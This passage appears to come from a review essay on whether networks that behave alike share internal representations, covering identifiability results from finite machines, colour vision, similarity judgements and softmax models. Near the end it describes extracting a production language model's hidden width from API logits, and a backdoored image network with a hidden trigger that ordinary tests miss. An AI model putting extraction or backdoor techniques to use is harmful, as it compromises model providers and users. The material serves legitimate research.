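where $X$ holds the training inputs and Braun and colleagues have scaled the noise in each layer to keep the formula simple. Large hidden activity magnifies errors in the readout weights, and large readout weights magnify errors in the first layer. For the three stimuli above, this sum is 21.1 in A and in B but 5.7 in C. The lowest possible value is 4.9, which a network reaches by shrinking C's hidden activity a little and enlarging its readout to match. Only solutions with minimum representation norm minimise the error under noise of this kind, so a network that has to work with unreliable connections has a reason to adopt a fixed geometry.

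This may explain why researchers so often find similar representations in different networks, and in networks and brains. Biological synapses are noisy, and weight decay, a common training penalty, favours small weights. Evidence also suggests that gradient descent, which usually trains networks by adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error, tends towards solutions with small norms even without an explicit penalty. But Braun and colleagues treat this as a bias of particular systems, not a general law. Anyone who relies on it to compare two systems has to argue that both were under such pressure.

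Nonlinear networks have at least some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Training from small initial weights gave the hidden activations a geometry that reflected the ten digit classes. They then altered the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 of the training images, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants. This change was required to preserve only the network's label for every training image, which it did, but changes that preserve the output exactly can also disrupt the geometry. For example, one can add hidden units that respond to the input in any way and give them readout weights of zero. When the researchers added noise to the weights, the networks with surplus or rescaled units lost accuracy faster than the originals, much as the linear theory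 predicts.

### Predicting one network from another

Many neuroscientists compare two systems by linear predictivity. They fit a linear regression to predict one system's activations from the other's, and report $R^2$, the share of the variance that the regression explains. They often take a high $R^2$ as evidence that the two systems process information in similar ways.

The adding networks give some reason for doubt. A's activations predict both B's and C's perfectly, even though A and B have different nearest neighbours. C's activations cannot predict A's, because they don't contain the difference between the two numbers, yet all three networks compute the same function. If we change A's readout weights to 1/3 and −1, it outputs $x_1 - x_2$, but its hidden layer stays the same. $R^2$ would therefore be 1 between the original and changed networks, although they compute different functions.

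Braun and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with random walks, in which a network's weights drift while its output stays fixed. They took ten walks through each of three classes of solution (least-squares, minimum representation norm and minimum weight norm) and predicted one network's activations from another's, both for pairs that computed the same function and for pairs that didn't. Computing the same function raised $R^2$ only slightly on average, and the class of solution mattered much more. Across different functions, predictions were best from least-squares networks, whose hidden units carry a lot of irrelevant information, and worst from minimum-weight-norm networks. Among networks computing the same function, the lowest scores came from predicting a network with free geometry from one with fixed geometry, as with C and A. A low $R^2$ can therefore arise simply because one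 network carries more surplus information than the other.

RSA had a related problem in the same simulations. Correlations involving a least-squares network rose and fell during the walk, although neither network's behaviour changed. Correlations were stable only between networks with fixed geometries, and even these were imperfect between the two fixed classes when both computed the same function.

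### Two ways to draw a skull

Networks A, B and C have hand-chosen weights, and Braun and colleagues steered the weights of theirs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that reached the same behaviour through two different histories. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel gives the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's responses at that resolution. Drawing each hidden unit's activity in the same way shows how the network builds up the picture.

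One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the weights of their networks and sometimes added units. The site set no target. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without altering its computation. To make the other network, they gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the evolved picture, for 100,000 steps on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. They made pairs for pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

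The copies look the same as the originals. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Kumar and colleagues call this a unified factored representation, because it encodes each regularity once and represents different features separately. The trained network has no symmetrical units in any of its 12 hidden layers. Its units show fine, irregular patterns that combine into a symmetrical skull only at the output, which Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation.

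The evolved and trained networks respond alike when left unchanged, but changing a single weight makes them behave differently. Weight noise had the same effect on the linear networks. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, changing a single weight swings the stem from side to side. The same kind of change in the trained networks usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry.

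*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) provides good evidence that a network can match a target's behaviour over essentially the whole range of inputs without showing how the network is organised internally. With that coverage, nobody can object that the test missed the informative stimuli. The paper says the trained network can closely match the target, which is more accurate than calling their outputs identical, because gradient descent reduced the error to a low value but not to zero.

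It is much weaker evidence about what networks usually learn. A network that draws only one skull gains nothing by encoding the skull's symmetry, since it can get each side right separately. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might well learn the symmetry, a possibility that Kumar and colleagues raise but leave to future work. They also chose famous Picbreeder images, and they contrast the networks largely by looking at pictures of their units. Testing the networks by changing their weights also gives the evolved networks some advantage. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce variations that people find appealing, whereas gradient descent only has to reduce the error.

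The trained network may be just as well organised, but along directions that do not line up with single units. A rotation would then reveal the order, and the two networks could even have the same geometry. Kumar and colleagues tried one natural rotation, onto the principal components of each layer, and the patterns became only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The evolved skull still varied in sensible ways, while the trained one still lost its shape. These results make a hidden order unlikely, though they concede that principal components are only one of many possible rotations. The study did not measure distances between the representations of different pixels, so it is more about how functions are divided among units than about representational geometry.

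Another objection is that the architectures differ. The evolved networks have few connections, while the trained copies connect every unit to all the units in the next layer. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* reports that gradient descent finds organised, compositional solutions only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. Kumar and colleagues had tried gradient descent on the original sparse skull network, and all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the picture. They had also repeated the dense version with ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and are far more common than Picbreeder's mixture of functions, and found the same disorder. So the disorder may depend on how the layers are connected as well as on gradient descent, but the two networks still produce the same picture with different internal representations.

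Kumar and colleagues also suggest that large language models are fractured, but here they have to argue from behaviour. In all three trials of each problem, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 instead of 9 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different procedures for stationery and for animals. But it could also have used a single procedure for adding and supplied that procedure with the wrong numbers when the sentence was about birds. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but they point out that we cannot tell from this whether its arithmetic is unified or merely covers more cases.

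### Equal accuracy after different training

Researchers comparing larger networks rarely have a complete record of their behaviour. They usually match the networks on a summary such as accuracy, so matched networks can still behave quite differently. For example, Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks on MNIST. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

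Mutlu counted a pair as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 training steps. He then measured CKA between the two networks at two layers, averaged the results and subtracted the average from 1, so a score of 0 would mean perfect agreement. The matched pairs averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. Mutlu takes this as evidence that the order of training has a lasting effect inside the network.

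However, the matched networks still gave different answers to 3.1 per cent of images, which is a lot for networks that make so few mistakes. After 10,000 steps, the average error rates for the two training orders were 1.40 and 1.52 per cent. If the two networks in a pair had never misclassified the same image, they would have disagreed on 2.91 per cent of images, the sum of the two rates. They disagreed on 2.74 per cent, so they hardly ever made a mistake on the same image, assuming that these figures all come from the same test images.

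Mutlu matched the networks' accuracy but not their function, and he says that matching accuracy does not make networks functionally identical. Some of the difference inside the networks may produce their different answers, in which case it is not an example of mimicry. One of his controls is consistent with this. When he replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which lets a little of the negative input through, the internal difference after 50,000 steps fell from 0.155 to 0.115, and disagreement fell from 2.56 to 1.44 per cent. With only five pairs, the change in the internal difference was not statistically significant.

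His other controls make it less likely that the internal difference is temporary or a by-product of learning different digits. He trained five more pairs for 50,000 steps on the full set, and their score at the end was 0.190. In another five pairs, both networks saw all ten digits throughout, but one saw upright images before images turned by 90 degrees and the other saw them in the reverse order. All five pairs matched in accuracy, with an average score of 0.162 and disagreement of 3.2 per cent.

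Mutlu also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, to identify the digit from one hidden layer. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the probes' accuracy on the two kinds of network differed by no more than half a percentage point. With 50 examples, probes on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were 0.58 points more accurate. The layer therefore contains the information needed to identify the digits in both kinds of network, but the information is arranged differently, making it slightly easier to extract from one kind when examples are few.

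These results come from one small architecture and one easy dataset. The internal score uses CKA, which can mislead, and covers only two layers. For one of those layers, Mutlu averaged over image positions, which discarded information about where each feature appeared. He also reports no pairs of networks that differed only in something trivial, such as the order of the images within a phase. Without such pairs, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.139 is due to task order and how much would follow from any small disturbance early in training.

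### A mug that looks like a cow

When networks are compared with people, the people's internal representations can also differ from what their responses suggest. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, used 27 photographs in nine sets of three. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object and a version of the object made to look like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The look-alikes separate looking like an animal from being one, two properties that occur together in most photographs.

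People arranged the photographs on a screen by similarity, using any criterion they liked. Bracci and colleagues also took two networks trained to classify photographs, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, and computed the similarities between each network's final-layer outputs. They then compared each set of similarities with two simple models. The animacy model groups the cow mug with the mug, since neither is alive, and the appearance model groups it with the cow.

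| Source of similarities | Correlation with animacy model | Correlation with appearance model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's arrangements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

People and networks both grouped a mug that resembles a cow mainly with the objects. They matched only partially, because people also gave some weight to the resemblance and the networks' final layers did not. Neither people nor networks had to name the mug, so the agreement concerns similarity rather than labels.

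Bracci and colleagues also scanned people's brains with functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. They concentrated on the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. There the result was reversed, with the appearance model fitting the activity patterns better than the animacy model. The pattern for a cow mug was more like the pattern for an animal than the pattern for an ordinary object, even while people were correctly reporting that the picture did not show a living animal. The front part of the region contained information about which animal a look-alike resembled, but no reliable information about which object it was. Someone with only the behavioural data would have guessed the wrong geometry for this region.

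In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) gave networks the same bias by training them explicitly on animal-shaped objects. Other changes did not produce it, including training networks to distinguish animate from inanimate things, giving them a preference for shape over texture, and adding recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. The bias in people may therefore have a quite specific origin.

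The result is compatible with evidence that human vision represents animacy itself. In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used visual anagrams, generated pictures that people can see as entirely different things although the image hardly changes. They conclude that the visual system represents animacy beyond simple features such as texture and shape. An anagram that people see as a dog also looks like a dog, so it separates animacy from low-level features but, unlike the cow mug, not from looking like an animal.

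### Whether one brain region speaks for the person

If we treat activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex as the human representation, people and networks represent the cow mug differently, and later processing in people makes up for much of the difference. We might reach another conclusion if we chose a later stage, since the person as a whole clearly knows that the object is a mug.

One reason for choosing this region is that neuroscientists widely regard it as the place where the brain builds up its representation of what an object is. Another is that many claims that networks resemble the brain rest on comparisons with it. Bracci and colleagues also searched the whole brain for areas where the animacy model fitted better than the appearance model and found none, so no other region in their data obviously matches the behaviour.

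That search does not show that the brain lacks the information. The animacy model fit the front part of the region to some degree, and patterns there differed between look-alikes and real animals. A readout that gave this weaker signal more weight could produce the arrangements people made. Overall similarity within a region need not reflect what later processing uses, just as the distances in network A do not show what sum it computes. Functional MRI could also miss a signal that is brief or spread among neighbouring cells.

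The choice of behaviour also matters. Arranging pictures by similarity is slow and gives people time to reflect on what each thing is. Bracci and colleagues suggest that a speeded task, such as finding a target among other pictures, might agree better with the cortical patterns. If so, a network that matched people's considered judgements might not match their quick responses.

Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, to track the response over time. At first, look-alikes produced activity very similar to that for animals and very different from that for ordinary objects. Signals reflecting what the look-alikes really were came later and were weaker. A network's final layer could therefore be a poor match for the early human response to a cow mug but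 a better match for the response a moment later.

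## What behaviour can establish, and on which assumptions

Systems that behave alike can differ inside, as the adding networks do, but behaviour can still reveal a good deal about a system's internal structure if the researcher already knows something about how it produces its responses. Statisticians call a structure identifiable when the data and stated assumptions determine it, either uniquely or up to a specified transformation such as a rotation. Proofs of identifiability exist for finite machines, colour vision, similarity judgements and two aspects of modern neural networks.

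### Finite machines

Suppose the system is a machine with a finite number of internal states. It starts in a fixed state and reads symbols one at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and each state has an output. In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about such a machine only by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs.

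A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 shows precisely what behaviour can establish about the states of a machine that outputs yes or no. Suppose the same continuation is added to two input strings, $u$ and $v$. If some continuation leads to different outputs, the machine must have been in different states after $u$ and after $v$, because from a single state it would have given the same output. If no continuation does, the two strings are equivalent. Grouping equivalent strings and making each group a state gives the smallest machine with this behaviour. Any other machine of that size with the same behaviour differs only in the names of its states.

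Two machines read 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. One has two states, even and odd. The other counts the 1s from 0 to 3, then starts again at 0, but reports only whether its count is odd.

| Input so far | State of the two-state machine | State of the counter | Report from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Even | 0 | Even |
| 1 | Odd | 1 | Odd |
| 11 | Even | 2 | Even |
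| 111 | Odd | 3 | Odd |
| 1111 | Even | 0 | Even |

The two machines agree on every string. The strings 1 and 111 are equivalent because adding the same continuation to both always leads to the same report. But the counter is in state 1 after the string 1 and in state 3 after 111, and no behavioural test can reveal this difference.

Behaviour shows that any deterministic machine with these reports must be in different states after 1 and after 11. It also shows how the states of any such machine relate to those of the smallest one. In the counter, 0 and 2 correspond to "even", and 1 and 3 to "odd". So behaviour determines which distinctions a system must make, but not which others it makes. In the terms that Pohl and colleagues use for brain recordings, both machines are perfectly sensitive to parity. But if the counter's four states are equally common, its specificity is only one half, because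 parity accounts for only half of the uncertainty about its state.

The theorem requires determinism. If a machine can move to any of several states on the same symbol, several smallest machines can have the same behaviour but different structures. The theorem also requires the machine's outputs for every string of any length. Even so, the test for equivalent strings is useful in practice, and researchers have based tests of language models' world models on it.

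### Colour matching

Most people have three kinds of cone, the receptors in the eye that serve daylight vision. In a colour-matching experiment, a test light fills one half of a disc, and a mixture of three fixed lights, the primaries, fills the other. The participant adjusts the amounts of the primaries until the two halves look the same. For some test lights, no mixture matches, so the participant adds one primary to the test side, and its amount is counted as negative.

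We can describe a light by a list $t$ of its power at 31 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10. Let $C$ be a 3 × 31 matrix whose rows give the sensitivities of the three kinds of cone at those wavelengths. Each entry of $Ct$ is the amount of light that one kind of cone absorbs. A cone's signal depends on how much light it absorbs and not on the wavelength, so two lights $t$ and $t'$ match when $Ct = Ct'$.

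Now multiply $C$ by any invertible 3 × 3 matrix $M$. The new sensitivities predict exactly the same matches:

$$MCt = MCt' \iff Ct = Ct'$$

Colour matches determine all 93 entries of the matrix $C$ once the nine numbers in $M$ are known. On their own, the matches identify a three-dimensional space of curves that contains the cone sensitivities, but not which three curves in that space belong to the cones.

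Let $P$ be a matrix whose three columns describe the primaries, and let $a$ be the amounts of them that match a test light $t$. A match means that $CPa = Ct$, so $a = (CP)^{-1}Ct$. An experimenter who matches one wavelength after another therefore obtains the curves $(CP)^{-1}C$, which are the true $C$ multiplied by an unknown 3 × 3 matrix. Different primaries give different curves that span the same space.

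Colour matching needs only a weak assumption about how the brain uses the cone signals. If two lights have the same effect on the cones, no later processing can tell them apart. But an experimenter who infers from a match that two lights have the same effect on the cones is assuming that lights with different effects would look different. If the brain discarded one of the three cone signals, two primaries would be enough for every match, and the experimenter would count two kinds of receptor instead of three.

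Three of the nine free numbers only set the overall height of each curve. The other six determine the curves' shapes, and the evidence for them came from colour-blind people. Arthur König and others in the nineteenth century assumed that certain colour-blind people lack one kind of cone but otherwise have normal cones. Such a person accepts every normal match, as well as pairs of lights that differ only in their effect on the missing cone. In the three-dimensional space of amounts $a$, the two lights in each of these extra pairs differ along the same direction. Specifying a direction in three dimensions takes two numbers, so the three types of colour blindness together provide all six.

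This evidence is still behavioural, and it depends on the remaining cones being normal. Later researchers could check more directly. Andrew Stockman and Lindsay Sharpe based their widely used cone curves, published in 2000, partly on data from colour-blind people whose genes showed which cone pigments they had. In 1987, Denis Baylor, Brian Nunn and Julie Schnapf published electrical recordings from single cones of macaque monkeys. After they allowed for the light that other parts of the eye absorb, the recorded curves predicted human colour matches well.

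### Similarity comparisons

A colour match establishes that two things are the same to an observer. An odd-one-out choice only puts distances in order, by showing that one pair is closer than another. With enough items, however, the order of the distances almost determines the distances themselves. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, consider a set of unknown points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The only data are comparisons of the form

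$$\|x_i - x_j\| < \|x_k - x_l\|$$

The full set of comparisons approximately determines a large finite set of points, up to a similarity transformation (rotation, reflection, shift and uniform rescaling). This was conjectured in the 1960s and has since been proved.

A few points on a line show how the order of distances restricts positions. With three points at 0, 1 and 3, the middle point could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.5 without changing the order of the three distances. Adding a fourth point at 1.9 gives six distances, which in order of size are 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.9, 2 and 3. If the end points stay at 0 and 3, this order requires the fourth point to lie beyond 1.5 and to be less than twice as far from 0 as the second point. The second point must therefore lie between 0.75 and 1.5, which is half its previous range, even though the fourth point's position is also uncertain.

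In the limiting case, the points fill a continuous region. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) reports that in Euclidean space, the only maps that preserve the order of all distances are similarity transformations. On a line, for example, such a map also preserves equal distances, so it takes midpoints to midpoints. The positions of the two ends therefore determine the position of the halfway point, then the quarters, the eighths and so on. According to *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019), when there are finitely many points, each can move slightly without changing any comparison, but the possible error shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows.

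The full set of comparisons is enormous. The 1,854 THINGS photographs have 1.7 million distances between them and about 1.5 trillion comparisons between those distances. Theorists have therefore studied smaller sets. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) covers triple comparisons, which test whether one item is closer to a second or a third. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) also establishes uniqueness from triple comparisons for very large problems. *Local Ordinal Embedding* (Terada and Luxburg, 2014) proves that local comparisons are enough in the limit of many points.

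An odd-one-out choice gives slightly less information than the triple comparisons do. If someone picks the candelabra, then the cat is closer to the dog than to the candelabra, and the dog is closer to the cat than to the candelabra. The choice doesn't show whether the candelabra is closer to the cat or to the dog. So even a complete set of 1.06 billion choices would directly give only two of the three comparisons for each triplet.

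Human choices also contain errors, and *Some theory for ordinal embedding* left open how many one can tolerate. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak later modelled these errors, in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, by assuming that noise reverses each comparison independently. In the THINGS data, independent reversals probably don't explain all the disagreement, because much of it seems to be between people. Different people may have somewhat different geometries, or use them differently, in which case the pooled choices describe an average.

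Above all, the result depends on the readout. The theorem recovers only the geometry that controls the responses, so it will miss anything that people represent but ignore when they judge similarity. Similarly, cosines don't depend on the length of an activation vector, so even perfect data from the toy layer would recover only its activations scaled to length 1. An experimenter who computes cosines for a network knows the readout formula, but nobody knows the corresponding formula for people. In the study of judgements made in the context of other images, a model that used the context predicted the judgements better, which gives some reason to doubt that one fixed set of distances underlies every choice.

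### Networks with a softmax output

Researchers often do know the readout of an artificial network. Image classifiers and language models usually end with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities. Let $f(x)$ be the representation in the last layer before the scores, a list of $M$ numbers. Each possible output $y$, such as a label or the next word, has its own weight vector $w_y$. The probability of $y$ is then

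$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y^{\mathsf T} f(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'}^{\mathsf T} f(x))}$$

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two such networks give the same probabilities for all inputs, their last-layer representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. In the proof below, primes mark the second network's quantities, and $y_0$ is one output chosen as a reference.

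1. Divide the probability of $y$ by the probability of $y_0$. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves $(w_y - w_{y_0})^{\mathsf T} f(x)$.
2. The networks have equal probabilities, so these log ratios are equal too: $(w_y - w_{y_0})^{\mathsf T} f(x) = (w'_y - w'_{y_0})^{\mathsf T} f'(x)$.
3. Repeat this for $M$ different outputs. Put the difference vectors in the columns of two square matrices, $L$ and $L'$. The $M$ equations become $L^{\mathsf T} f(x) = L'^{\mathsf T} f'(x)$.
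4. If $L$ and $L'$ are invertible, then $f(x) = A f'(x)$, where $A = (L^{\mathsf T})^{-1} L'^{\mathsf T}$. The matrix $A$ contains only output weights, so it is the same for every input.

The fourth step needs $M$ linearly independent difference vectors, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least $M + 1$ possible outputs. Language models usually have plenty. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible output tokens (words and pieces of words), far more than the units in its last layer. Many image classifiers fail the condition. VGG-19 has 4,096 units in its last hidden layer but only 1,000 ImageNet classes, which give at most 999 independent differences. Its representation can therefore vary in at least 3,097 directions without changing the output probabilities.

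Even when the condition holds, two softmax networks that agree exactly on every probability are only guaranteed to have last layers that match up to a linear map. Such a map can change the cosines between representations, just as tripling one unit of the toy layer changed the odd one out. The proof also does not cover earlier layers, which may differ as much as the hidden layers of the adding networks.

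Real networks never agree exactly. Roeder and colleagues present evidence that separately trained networks come closer to linear equivalence with more data, more capacity and longer training. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations. The paper measures the difference between two networks' probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each input, this is the sum over outputs of the log of the ratio of the first network's probability to the second's, weighted by the first's. The sum is then averaged over inputs, and the average is zero only when the two networks' distributions are the same.

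The problem arises because the KL divergence weights each output by its probability. Suppose one network looks at a photograph of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9999, "dog" 0.00009 and "truck" 0.00001. A second network gives "cat" the same probability but swaps the other two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0002, but the log ratio of "dog" to "truck" is 2.2 in the first network and −2.2 in the second. The proof of linear equivalence relies on these log ratios, which barely affect the KL divergence because both outputs are so unlikely.

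Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. They place the representations of each class near that class's weight vector, then rearrange the classes in the second network so that different classes are neighbours. As the weight vectors grow longer, each network assigns more probability to its top class, and the order of the remaining outputs affects the KL divergence less. In one simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while an index of linear agreement that runs from 0 to 1 never rose above 0.001.

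They also found rearranged classes in trained networks. Two networks with only two units in the last layer learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other, between the automobiles and the horses. The networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a linear agreement of 0.55. This pair shows that equal performance does not imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal output distributions, because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, higher than at the start of the simulation.

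Similar outputs can guarantee similar representations if closeness is measured differently. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares log probabilities without weighting them by the probabilities, so unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. If this distance between two networks is at most $\epsilon$, a measure of the dissimilarity between their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of units in the representation. This bound is informative only when it is below 1. With two units, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.25, but the distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55. With 1,000 units, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.0005.

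Inferring a network's last layer from its behaviour requires precise probabilities for the outputs that the network hardly ever gives. An accuracy score discards these probabilities. They are often available for a network, but people give only choices, and a person would give an answer with a probability of 0.00009 about once in 11,000 trials. Even with that much data, one would have to assume that the human readout has the form of a softmax.

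### The width of a language model

A researcher who knows a model's architecture but cannot see inside the model can still measure part of its internals. In a typical language model, the last hidden state $h$ is a list of $H$ numbers, where $H$ is the hidden width. The model multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, and $V$ is usually much larger than $H$. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same $H$ columns of $W$.

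Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and gives its four tokens the scores $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$, where $(h_1, h_2)$ is the hidden state. One prompt gives the hidden state (2, 1) and the scores (2, 1, 3, 1). Another gives (1, 3) and the scores (1, 3, 4, −2). A third gives (3, 4) and the scores (3, 4, 7, −1), which are the sum of the first two lists. No matter how many prompts the researcher tries, at most two of the lists will be linearly independent.

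In general, put the scores for $n$ prompts in a matrix $Q$, with a column for each prompt, and the hidden states in a matrix $S$. Then

$$Q = WS, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le H$$

where the rank is the number of linearly independent columns. As *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) explains, the width is an upper limit on the rank, and in practice the two are equal because the hidden states and $W$ both have full rank. The researcher also needs at least $H$ prompts. If the model reports log probabilities instead of scores, subtracting the value for one reference token from all the others removes the normalising sum, just as in the softmax proof.

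*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) turns this into a procedure. Computers round numbers, which makes the rank of a matrix of scores hard to determine directly. The attack instead computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the scores vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and estimates the width from where those values drop sharply. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at the 2,048th value. For a model with a width of 768, the estimate was 757. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the same principle to estimate the unpublished width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They put the cost of their queries to that model at under 1,000 dollars.

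The width gives the size of the representation, not what it encodes. Since $W$ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden states, the outputs leave an $H \times H$ matrix undetermined. For Pythia 1.4B, that is 4.2 million numbers. The same mathematics applies to colour matching, where three kinds of receptor leave nine numbers undetermined. If a model uses only some of its available directions, the rank will be lower than the width, so the rank gives only a minimum for the width unless we assume full rank. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* proposes that providers make small changes to the scores to prevent an accurate estimate of the rank.

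| System | Assumption | Responses required | What they fix | What stays free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite machine | Deterministic, with a fixed starting state | Outputs for every string | The smallest machine, up to the names of its states | Any extra states |
| Colour vision | Cones add up the light they absorb, and the brain keeps all their signals | All matches between lights | The space that contains the cone curves | A 3 × 3 matrix |
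| Similarity judgements | Points in a Euclidean space, and responses that report the order of distances | Comparisons among very many items | Approximate relative distances | Rotation, reflection, shift and scale, and whatever the judgement ignores |
| Softmax network | A known form of output, with enough diverse outputs | Exact probabilities for every input | The last layer, up to an invertible linear map | That map, and all earlier layers |
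| Language model with known architecture | Scores linear in the hidden state, and matrices of full rank | Full lists of scores for at least as many prompts as the width | The hidden width | An $H \times H$ matrix, and all earlier processing |

### From all inputs to a finite test

Several of these results require responses to every possible input, which no experiment can collect. Moore proved that for any finite set of tests on a finite machine, some other machine with different behaviour would give the same results. For example, a machine could report parity correctly until it has read a hundred 1s and answer "even" from then on, and tests on strings of fewer than a hundred symbols would not reveal the error.

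With a known limit on the number of states, a finite set of tests can establish whether two machines behave alike on all strings. If two machines with at most ten states each behave differently, they do so on some string of at most 19 symbols. About a million tests, one for each such string of 0s and 1s, would therefore be enough. The same argument is useless for a large network. A thousand activations stored with 16 bits each can take $2^{16{,}000}$ combinations of values, so the argument would require testing impossibly long strings.

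Linearity is a much more powerful assumption. Once an experimenter has matched the 31 single wavelengths, the matches for all mixtures of them follow, because the amounts of the primaries add up. The softmax proof supports a conclusion of intermediate strength. Its third and fourth steps apply to each input separately, with the same matrix $A$. If two networks give exactly equal probabilities on the tested inputs, their representations of those inputs are linearly related, but the proof doesn't establish how their representations of untested inputs are related.

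Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid sampling by computing similarity from the weights. They want a measure that doesn't depend on a particular dataset, stays the same when changes to the weights don't affect the function, and is practical for large networks. They argue that comparisons of behaviour do depend on the dataset, and demonstrate this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only when the input contains a trigger.

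Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Partway through training, they began stamping a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the training images and labelling those images 9, whatever digit they showed. The network learned to answer 9 for 96 per cent of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean images remained 85 per cent in training and 81 per cent in testing. The researchers then compared saved copies of the network from before and after the change. For each similarity measure, they took the average similarity within each period and subtracted the average similarity between the periods, so a higher figure is a clearer sign that something had changed.

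| Measure of similarity | Difference between the periods |
| --- | --- |
| Responses to clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| Their measure, whole network | 0.24 |
| Their measure, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Responses to stamped images | 0.62 |

Behaviour gave the clearest sign, but only on images that contained the trigger, a diamond. A researcher who did not know about the diamond would have had no reason to test such images.

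The measure works because these networks multiply pairs of linear combinations of the input, instead of applying functions such as ReLU, so each output is a polynomial. Two polynomials agree on all inputs exactly when they have the same coefficients after like terms such as $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are combined. The measure is in effect a cosine between the two networks' coefficients. It equals the networks' average agreement over random Gaussian inputs, but it can be computed without running them.

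Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that a score of 1 means that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. They describe the measure as a check on whether the networks carry out identical internal logic, which is a stronger claim. The three adding networks would all score 1 with one another despite their different hidden geometries. So the measure can establish that behaviour matches on all inputs rather than only on a sample, but not that the internal representations match. Scores below 1 also need care, because Gaussian noise is very different from photographs, and two networks could agree well on one and badly on the other.

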